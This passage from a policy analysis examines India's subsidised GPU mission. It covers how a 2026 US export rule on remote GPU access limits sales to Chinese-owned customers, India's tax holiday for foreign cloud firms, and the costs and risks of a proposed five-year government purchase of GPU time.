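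The rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, recommends that companies comment on the threshold in particular, which could still change. The firm also says BIS's current position on the legal status of earlier deals that gave Chinese companies remote access is "contestable".

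The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an earlier attempt to control AI chips worldwide. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licence requirements, and exporters had 120 days after publication to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, as that period was ending, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule formally withdraws it.

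### How many GPUs count as "significant"?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, a measure of a chip's peak speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

An H100 SXM can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. At that rating, roughly 760 chips add up to 12 million TPP. The next table repeats the calculation for other chips, using the manufacturers' published peak speeds.

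| Chip | TPP per chip (approximate) | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM or H200 SXM | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 220 |

As Morrison Foerster describe it, the rule is based on the computing power that a data centre provides to companies in the restricted group, not its total size. Yotta can run 8,192 H100s without a licence as long as Chinese-owned companies can use no more than about 760 of them and no other chips.

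This threshold is high for many of the suppliers. Jio lists 752 H200s under the mission, with a combined TPP of about 11.9 million, so it could rent all of them to a Chinese company and stay just under the limit. CMS and Orient each list 700 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 11.1 million per company. All three suppliers also list other chips, and may own more outside the mission. But Yotta's H100s alone total nearly 11 times the limit, and its B200s total almost 25 times.

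TPP measures only speed, so renting 1,000 H100s for a week seems to count as much as renting them for three years, although it provides less than a hundredth of the computing.

### An Indian supplier with a Chinese-owned customer

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company wants 1,000 H100s from a supplier in Navi Mumbai. The customer is registered in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is in China and 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence before the customer starts work.

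If the customer wants only 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP), this rule doesn't require a licence. But the supplier has to keep track of how much its other customers rent. If a second Chinese-owned company rents 300 H100s in the same data centre, the two together use 12.6 million TPP, which presumably puts the supplier over the limit even though each customer is under it.

Putting the second customer in another building may not avoid the limit, because it also applies across "linked data centres", sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they operate as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-owned customers from the rest. By the firm's description, a supplier with two truly separate data centres could serve up to about 760 H100s' worth of Chinese demand from each. BIS may not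 have intended this and might rule it out in the final version.

E2E's known foreign orders include one from November that would rent roughly 190 to 280 GPUs. Even if all of them were B200s, they would total about 10 million TPP at most, which is under the limit that would apply if the unnamed customer had a Chinese parent. The April order, for perhaps 590 to 880 GPUs, could have passed the limit with H200s if the customer had been Chinese-owned, but E2E describes the customer as American.

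Yotta can't tell from its contract with Nvidia alone who uses Nvidia's cloud service, so Chinese-owned companies might have indirect access to Yotta's chips. If they used more than about 220 of the B300s through the service, Yotta's data centre would be providing them with significant computing power. Gupta says the service's customers there are European, which would avoid the problem, but under the new rule Yotta needs to be sure of this.

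Services that charge per token are harder to judge. A Chinese company that sends questions to an open model on E2E's Blaze service uses E2E's GPUs without renting any particular one. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, so such use could count toward the limit, but it is unclear how E2E should convert tokens into TPP. If Blaze's 1,024 Blackwell GPUs are B200s, they total about 37 million TPP, and Chinese-owned companies would have to use about a third of the cluster to reach the limit.

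A supplier that breaks the rule has much more to lose than the contract. Renting out 760 H100s around the clock at $2.50 an hour each brings in about $17 million a year, which is roughly the most a supplier can earn from Chinese-owned customers on H100s without a licence. Yotta would have little reason to break the rule for a somewhat larger Chinese contract, because export restrictions could stop it from receiving the next-generation Nvidia chips on which it is preparing to spend $7.5 billion.

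Nvidia and its resellers are also putting pressure on cloud companies. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners faced a "51% non-Chinese quota", which presumably means that at least 51% of their capacity must go to non-Chinese customers. The American rule is far stricter for a company of Yotta's size, since 49% of its listed H100s would be about 4,000 chips, more than five times what it can rent to Chinese-owned companies without a licence.

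After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026) reports that by 26 November chip sellers were giving similar warnings to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. The sellers themselves need a licence if they know that a buyer will use the chips to serve large Chinese customers, so Indian suppliers should expect questions about their customers when they order more GPUs.

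### Can the suppliers still sell to anyone in the world?

Indian suppliers can sell computing time to nearly anyone, but only in limited quantities. When Business Standard published the officials' plan on 12 October, American law probably did not prevent an Indian data centre from renting thousands of H100s to a Chinese company. It now prevents this unless BIS grants a licence. The officials may have known that a rule was coming, since Wiley Rein call it "long-awaited", but the plan as Aryan reports it makes no exception for any country.

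Losing these customers could hurt, because Chinese companies seem to be among the keenest buyers of computing time abroad. Nvidia would have little need for a 51% quota unless some of its partners were renting out much of their capacity to Chinese companies. Downing also reports that a B300 rack costs $2.8 million on the black market, which suggests that Chinese companies would pay well for legal access too. But neither Yotta nor E2E, the two largest known exporters, has reported a Chinese customer, so the rule may not take away any of their existing business.

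The rule may make India more attractive to other foreign customers. It adds a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The first four compete with India for Asian data-centre business. Companies with an American parent can still send chips there without a licence if they meet reporting requirements, but a local competitor of Yotta's in Malaysia needs one. If licences take months, some customers who need GPUs soon may buy computing time from India instead.

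India could lose this advantage. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS says it will monitor those that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. One careless supplier could therefore cause trouble for other Indian companies, including those that sell only at home. If the government encourages all its suppliers to look for customers abroad, it has good reason to check that they know who those customers are. Aryan doesn't report any plan for such checks.

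### The tax holiday to 2047

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed the tax holiday in her budget on 1 February 2026. Once Parliament had passed the Finance Bill, the holiday was to run from 1 April 2026 until 31 March 2047, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*. The conditions described here are those proposed in February.

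The tax holiday removes a risk for foreign cloud companies. A country can normally tax part of a foreign company's profits if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a substantial business presence such as an office or factory. Taxscan's *India's New Cloud Gambit* (2026) explains that foreign cloud companies worried Indian tax officials would treat servers in an Indian data centre as a permanent establishment. A company serving European customers from Mumbai might then have owed Indian tax on part of its European profits.

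Under the proposal, a foreign company that sells cloud services around the world from Indian data centres pays no Indian tax on that income. To qualify, it must buy its data-centre services from an Indian operator, and the government must have "notified" both companies, meaning officially named them as eligible. The foreign company can sell to users in India only through an Indian reseller.

The Indian companies involved don't get the exemption. India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer* says Indian cloud providers don't qualify. The data-centre operator and the reseller both pay tax on their profits, according to Vikaspedia's *Budget 2026–27 sets the stage for India as a global hub*.

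| Who earns the income | What it comes from | Indian tax under the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign cloud company | Customers outside India | Exempt |
| Foreign cloud company | Indian users, through an Indian reseller | Exempt |
| Indian reseller | Its profit on sales to Indian users | Taxable |
| Indian data-centre operator | Services to the foreign cloud company | Taxable |
| Indian cloud company | Its own sales in India or abroad | Taxable |

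Yotta's contract with Nvidia could qualify. If the government notified both companies, Nvidia's profit on sales to its European customers would be free of Indian tax, while Yotta would pay tax as usual on what it earned from the contract. Yotta would benefit only indirectly, if the exemption persuaded Nvidia to rent more GPUs or pay more for them.

A foreign AI developer that rents GPUs to train its own model doesn't obviously qualify for the tax holiday, because it isn't selling cloud services. E2E's American customer from April seems to be in this position. So the holiday may do little for the startups and AI labs that a supplier with a few hundred idle H100s would probably approach first.

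E2E's new Delaware subsidiary is legally a foreign company, so it might try to claim the exemption. But the government would have to name it in an official notification, and Indian tax law can treat a foreign company as Indian if its managers really run it from India. E2E hasn't said that it plans to try.

The proposal also makes it easier for a foreign company to use its own data centre in India instead of renting from a supplier. When the company and the data centre belong to the same group, tax officials normally have to check that the price one charges the other is realistic. Under a proposed "safe harbour", they would accept a profit of 15% on the data centre's costs without a detailed check. A data centre that cost ₹100 crore a year to run would declare and pay tax on a profit of ₹15 crore, and the foreign parent's income from selling the cloud service would be exempt.

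This could become a problem for suppliers that want to sell directly abroad. If an American cloud company and E2E both sold GPU time from the same Indian city to a customer in Germany, only E2E would owe Indian tax on its profit. The American company would still owe tax at home, so its advantage may be small. The same applies to sales inside India.

PIB justifies the length of the holiday by saying that data centres need a lot of money upfront, take years to pay off and depend on stable policy. That makes sense for a building with its own substation, which can last for decades. But most of the mission's GPUs will be worn out or obsolete by the early 2030s, so their owners need customers long before 2047.

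## What would a five-year government purchase change?

The government would pay for GPU time whether or not anybody used it, so the risk of idle GPUs would shift from suppliers to the government. Buying five years of time on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer chips would cost about ₹11,000 crore to ₹14,000 crore at official prices, more than the budget of the whole IndiaAI Mission. The purchase would also keep those chips available to Indian users if suppliers found better-paying customers abroad.

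### The fourth bidding round

Six existing suppliers passed the technical stage of the fourth round: Cyfuture, E2E, Netmagic, Sify, Tata Communications and Yotta. So did the three newcomers, Paradigmit, RackBank and UrsaCompute. Yotta offered 17,000 of Nvidia's B300s and said they would serve both the mission and Yotta's global clients. So the government knew that Yotta wanted foreign customers for these chips months before officials talked about encouraging foreign sales.

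Bidders complained that costs were rising and that contracts were too short to justify large investments. The longest rental on IndiaAI's price list is 12 months, but a company that borrows to buy B300s will need several years to repay the loan.

IndiaAI had issued a letter of intent by 28 April 2026. That day, Telecom Live reported that the lowest price for a B200 had fallen to ₹290.70 an hour. By late October, IndiaAI's *Price Calculator* also listed the B300, at ₹351 an hour on demand and ₹319.50 with a 12-month reservation. IndiaAI's March price guide doesn't list the B300, so the fourth round probably set these prices. The on-demand price comes to $3.77, less than half the median advertised price in August.

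The winners' names aren't public, but one of the newcomers is probably the fifteenth supplier. IndiaAI's list probably predates the result, since it includes no B300s and none of the three newcomers.

### What the government would buy

In October an official told Business Standard that MeitY had changed the terms of its latest bidding round, which is to add 10,000 GPUs. The government would buy five years of GPU time from the winners and give it to startups, researchers and others as they apply. The official said this would give the suppliers a proper valuation and help them attract investors.

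It isn't clear whether the "latest" round the official mentioned is the fourth. If it is, MeitY changed the terms after companies had submitted their prices, and a losing bidder could complain that it would have bid lower with five years of guaranteed income. If the official meant a new round, there may be no winners yet. The official's example prices, ₹168 for an MI300X and ₹57 for a Gaudi 2, don't show which round was meant, because they date from the second.

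The size of the purchase is also uncertain. "Five years' worth" of GPU time could mean every hour on all 10,000 chips or some guaranteed minimum, and Vaishnaw publicly promised only *up to* five years, in phases. The estimates below assume the government buys every hour on all 10,000 chips for the full five years, the largest purchase possible under the plan.

### Who pays for an idle GPU?

At the moment, the supplier bears the risk that its GPUs will sit idle. Gupta told CIO Insider that Yotta, for example, could offer its 8,192 H100s only after users had taken all 700 that E2E had committed.

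Under the purchase, the government would pay for all the hours and recover some of the money from users. If users still pay 60% of the price, the government's costs are:

current terms = 0.4 × price × hours used

five-year purchase = price × (hours bought − 0.6 × hours used)

The difference is the price of the unused hours. The table shows the effect for 10,000 B200s over five years, at the 12-month price of ₹251.10 an hour.

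| Share of hours used | Government's cost, current terms | Government's cost, purchase | Suppliers' income, current terms | Suppliers' income, purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | ₹970 crore | ₹9,550 crore | ₹2,420 crore | ₹11,000 crore |
| 50% | ₹2,200 crore | ₹7,700 crore | ₹5,500 crore | ₹11,000 crore |
| 100% | ₹4,400 crore | ₹4,400 crore | ₹11,000 crore | ₹11,000 crore |

The purchase costs the government no more than the current subsidy if Indian users take every hour, but almost ten times as much if they take only 22%, as they did in early 2026.

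The government would be betting on much higher demand. The purchase comes to 438 million GPU-hours (10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours a year × 5 years). That is 47 times the 9.318 million GPU-hours that the mission had sanctioned by the summer, or only about twice as much if that official total is actually in GPU-days.

New figures make it more likely that the 9.318 million is in GPU-days, not GPU-hours. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* summarises an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October. Companies building foundation models were promised ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore in subsidies, which leaves ₹217 crore for everyone else. If the 9.318 million were in GPU-hours and covered only those other users, their subsidy should be about ₹57 crore at the H100 rate. Approvals since July could explain some of the difference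 between ₹57 crore and ₹217 crore, but probably not all of it. If the total is in GPU-days and covers all users, the subsidy is ₹57 per GPU-hour, which is a normal amount.

The same analysis found that model builders received 83% of the subsidy through only 16 approvals, while researchers, students and fellows together received 0.8%. If a few of the model builders finished training or moved to another cloud, the government could have thousands of prepaid GPUs with nobody to use them. The purchase wouldn't make it easier for other users to apply. It would also give suppliers less reason to look for Indian users, because they would be paid the same whether or not their GPUs were used.

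### What would it cost?

The purchase is likely to cost more than the official's two examples suggest. The table adds the average L1 price and the 12-month prices of the newer Nvidia chips.

| Chip | ₹ per GPU-hour | 10,000 GPUs for five years | Share of the mission's computing budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 57 | ₹2,500 crore | 55% |
| Average L1 price | 115 | ₹5,000 crore | 110% |
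| AMD MI300X | 168 | ₹7,400 crore | 161% |
| Nvidia B200 | 251.10 | ₹11,000 crore | 241% |
| Nvidia B300 | 319.50 | ₹14,000 crore | 306% |

The last two rows are the most realistic, because the government was looking mostly for B200s in February and Yotta has offered B300s. Few people would choose the Gaudi 2 if they were buying 10,000 new GPUs in 2026.

If the ₹1,275 crore in promised subsidies is the only money taken from the mission's ₹4,568 crore computing budget, about ₹3,290 crore is left. At the 12-month price, that would pay for 10,000 B200s for only 18 months, or about 3,000 for five years. Vaishnaw's figure for the government's own use was also 3,000, which may be a coincidence, but the budget would cover a purchase of that size.

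A purchase that began in early 2027 would run until early 2032, about three years after the mission ends, so another programme would have to pay for the remaining years. Ten thousand B200s would cost ₹2,200 crore a year, more than twice the entire mission's 2026–27 budget of ₹1,000 crore. Even if users bought every available hour, the government would still have to pay ₹880 crore a year.

The government should be able to get a better price than this. IndiaAI has no official price for rentals longer than a year, and suppliers who bid under the old terms had to allow for idle time. On the earlier assumptions about hardware prices, interest and electricity, a B200 in constant use costs its owner about $1.70 to $2.05 an hour, before staff and buildings. The 12-month price is $2.70, and a supplier that had sold every hour in advance could accept less and still make money.

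Nvidia has a four-year contract to pay Yotta roughly $2.75 (₹256) an hour for each B300. At that price, 10,000 B300s would cost the government about ₹11,200 crore over five years, ₹2,800 crore less than at the 12-month price. It would be strange for the government to pay a quarter more an hour than Nvidia when it is committing to the same number of chips for longer.

Yotta may also need a contract like this for the B300s it has promised the mission. A government purchase at the 12-month price would bring in $1.5 billion, most of the $1.8 billion that Gorilla's forecast seems to require from customers other than Nvidia. Neither the government nor Yotta has announced such a deal.

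### What if prices fall or the chips age?

If the contract fixes the price for five years, the government loses when rental prices fall. Low L1 prices give it some protection. The 12-month L1 price of a B200 is $2.70, while the median advertised price in August was $6.22. If that median fell by 20% a year, it would take nearly four years to reach $2.70. At 35% a year, it would take two.

This probably makes the purchase look safer than it is, because customers who rent thousands of GPUs for years pay less than the median advertised price. The official price of a B300 is already higher than what Nvidia seems to pay Yotta.

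The government would gain if prices rose, as they did in early 2026. The suppliers would then regret a fixed price and might be tempted to keep their best machines or staff for other customers.

Users may no longer want the chips, even at a good price, once they can rent Nvidia's Vera Rubin. An Indian startup pays about ₹174 an hour for a subsidised B200 on demand. If a Vera Rubin chip trains the startup's models 3.5 times as fast, it would be better value at any price below ₹610 ($6.56) an hour. Yotta's estimated break-even price for a Vera Rubin chip is between $5.20 and $8.60 an hour, depending on how much customers use it, so the B200 could lose its price advantage well before 2032.

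The older chips could still run finished models. The machines the government reserved for training might do this simpler work in their last two or three years, and the government might have to charge less for them.

The government would also have to choose the chips carefully. NxtGen, one of the suppliers, warned in its reply to the first-round letter of intent that the government shouldn't pay exorbitant prices for weak GPUs such as the A100 and L4, according to CIO Insider. NxtGen was selling newer chips, so it had an interest in saying this, but IndiaAI's prices support the warning. A machine with eight 40GB A100s, a chip from 2020, costs ₹3,175.66 an hour, or ₹397 per chip, which is more than a B300 costs.

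Buying in phases, as Vaishnaw described, would reduce these risks. If the government bought 2,000 GPUs at a time, it could check whether people used them, then buy a newer chip or negotiate a lower price. It could also ask for the right to swap old chips for new ones. Suppliers would want to be paid for that right, and investors would value a contract less if the government could change or end it early, so the government would have to give up some flexibility to provide the certainty suppliers asked for.

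### Could foreign customers crowd out Indian ones?

Once the chips are busy, suppliers could earn more from other customers than from the mission, because those customers pay much higher prices. The table compares on-demand L1 (lowest-bid) prices with the commercial prices in E2E Networks' *Simple GPU pricing that scales with your AI ambitions* and on Shakti Cloud, Yotta's GPU rental service. Both price lists are undated, and E2E's dollar prices are converted at ₹93.

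| Chip | L1 price, ₹ per hour | E2E's list price, ₹ per hour | Yotta's list price, ₹ per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 153 | 371 | 428 |
| Nvidia H200 | 140 | 492 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 291 | 743 | 473 |

Large customers will negotiate discounts, but suppliers will still have an incentive to sell abroad. At a realistic foreign price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a supplier with 1,000 fully booked H100s would earn about ₹70 crore more a year from foreign customers than from the mission's users.

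Most of the mission's GPUs are idle, so selling time on them abroad takes little away from Indian users. But demand can change before a contract ends. Yadav reports that the foreign developer that signed with E2E in November gets its GPUs for 36 months. If Indian demand recovers in 2027, those chips will still be in use until late 2029. And since IndiaAI's longest rental is 12 months, a supplier may prefer the foreign contract for its length as well as its price.

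Some Indian companies may already be short of chips. Thirteen days after the report of weak uptake, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian AI companies that had funding but were struggling to get chips, memory and power. This account and the official's can both be right if the idle chips are mostly older ones, or if companies in a hurry can't get through the mission's application process.

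Crowding out is most likely to begin with the newest GPUs. Indian startups have little reason to worry about foreigners renting idle H100s, but more reason to worry about them renting B200s, which only Yotta supplies to the mission.

The five-year purchase would keep the 10,000 GPUs it covers available to Indian users, as long as the contract reserves the hours for them. Suppliers would already have been paid for those hours and couldn't sell them to anyone else. The purchase wouldn't protect access to the roughly 38,000 GPUs from earlier rounds, whose computing time officials want suppliers to sell abroad. If Indian users wanted those too, the government would have to buy time on them or require suppliers to keep some free.

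The contract also needs to cover prepaid hours that no Indian user wants. The supplier would be paid twice if it could resell them and keep the money, but banning resale would waste them. The government could let suppliers sell these hours abroad for short periods and take most of the revenue. At 22% use, about 342 million of the 438 million hours would be unused, and selling them all at ₹150 each would bring in ₹5,100 crore. That estimate is optimistic because customers pay less for GPUs they may have to give up at short notice, but even a fraction of that revenue would be worth having.

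### Should the suppliers sell abroad?

The main argument for foreign sales, which the senior official made to Business Standard, is that an idle GPU benefits no one. Vaishnaw has also supported some foreign use of the GPUs. In September 2025 he said the government planned to share computing capacity with some Global South countries, as Aryan's *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* reports. Sharing capacity with friendly countries is diplomacy, so it doesn't mean he would support selling it to an American AI lab at commercial rates.

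The government can let suppliers sell these hours abroad while it fixes the application process, which might lead Indian users to take some of them. It makes little sense to keep GPUs empty in the meantime.

Foreign sales would also keep the suppliers in business until Indian demand picks up, and help them pay for more chips. But Yotta plans to order 95,000 GPUs, and if it rents most of them to foreign companies for four or five years, Indian startups may get them only when they are old. India would still have the data centres, the power connections and the engineers who know how to run them, all of which last longer than the chips.

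One argument against foreign sales is that public money should not build a business for foreign companies. On the Digital India website, the government describes the scheme as providing GPUs to Indian startups and academia at an affordable rate. Critics of the mission have so far written more about which Indians benefit than about foreign sales. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call computing time a scarce public resource and want the government to judge its allocation by openness and by support for early experiments. They don't discuss foreign sales, but people who think too few Indians have access would presumably want more Indians to get it before foreigners do.

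This objection is weak under the current terms, because foreign customers get none of the subsidy. Belonging to a government scheme may have made it easier for the supplier to raise money, but the supplier took the risk of buying the chips.

The objection becomes much stronger if the government buys five years of computing time. A supplier could borrow against the government's contract to buy more chips for customers abroad. Taxpayers would then bear the risk on the Indian business while the supplier's owners kept the profit from the foreign one. That might still be a good deal for India, but the government would have reason to ask for something in return, such as a lower price or priority access to the new chips.

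The government may take a stake in Sarvam, an AI startup whose GPUs it subsidises. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* cites an official as saying that support under the mission should bring the state some value in return. Sarvam's latest funding round valued it at about $1.5 billion, so a 1–2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the roughly $11 million subsidy reported for its GPUs. A five-year purchase could be worth a hundred times that subsidy to the suppliers, but no official has mentioned asking them for a stake.
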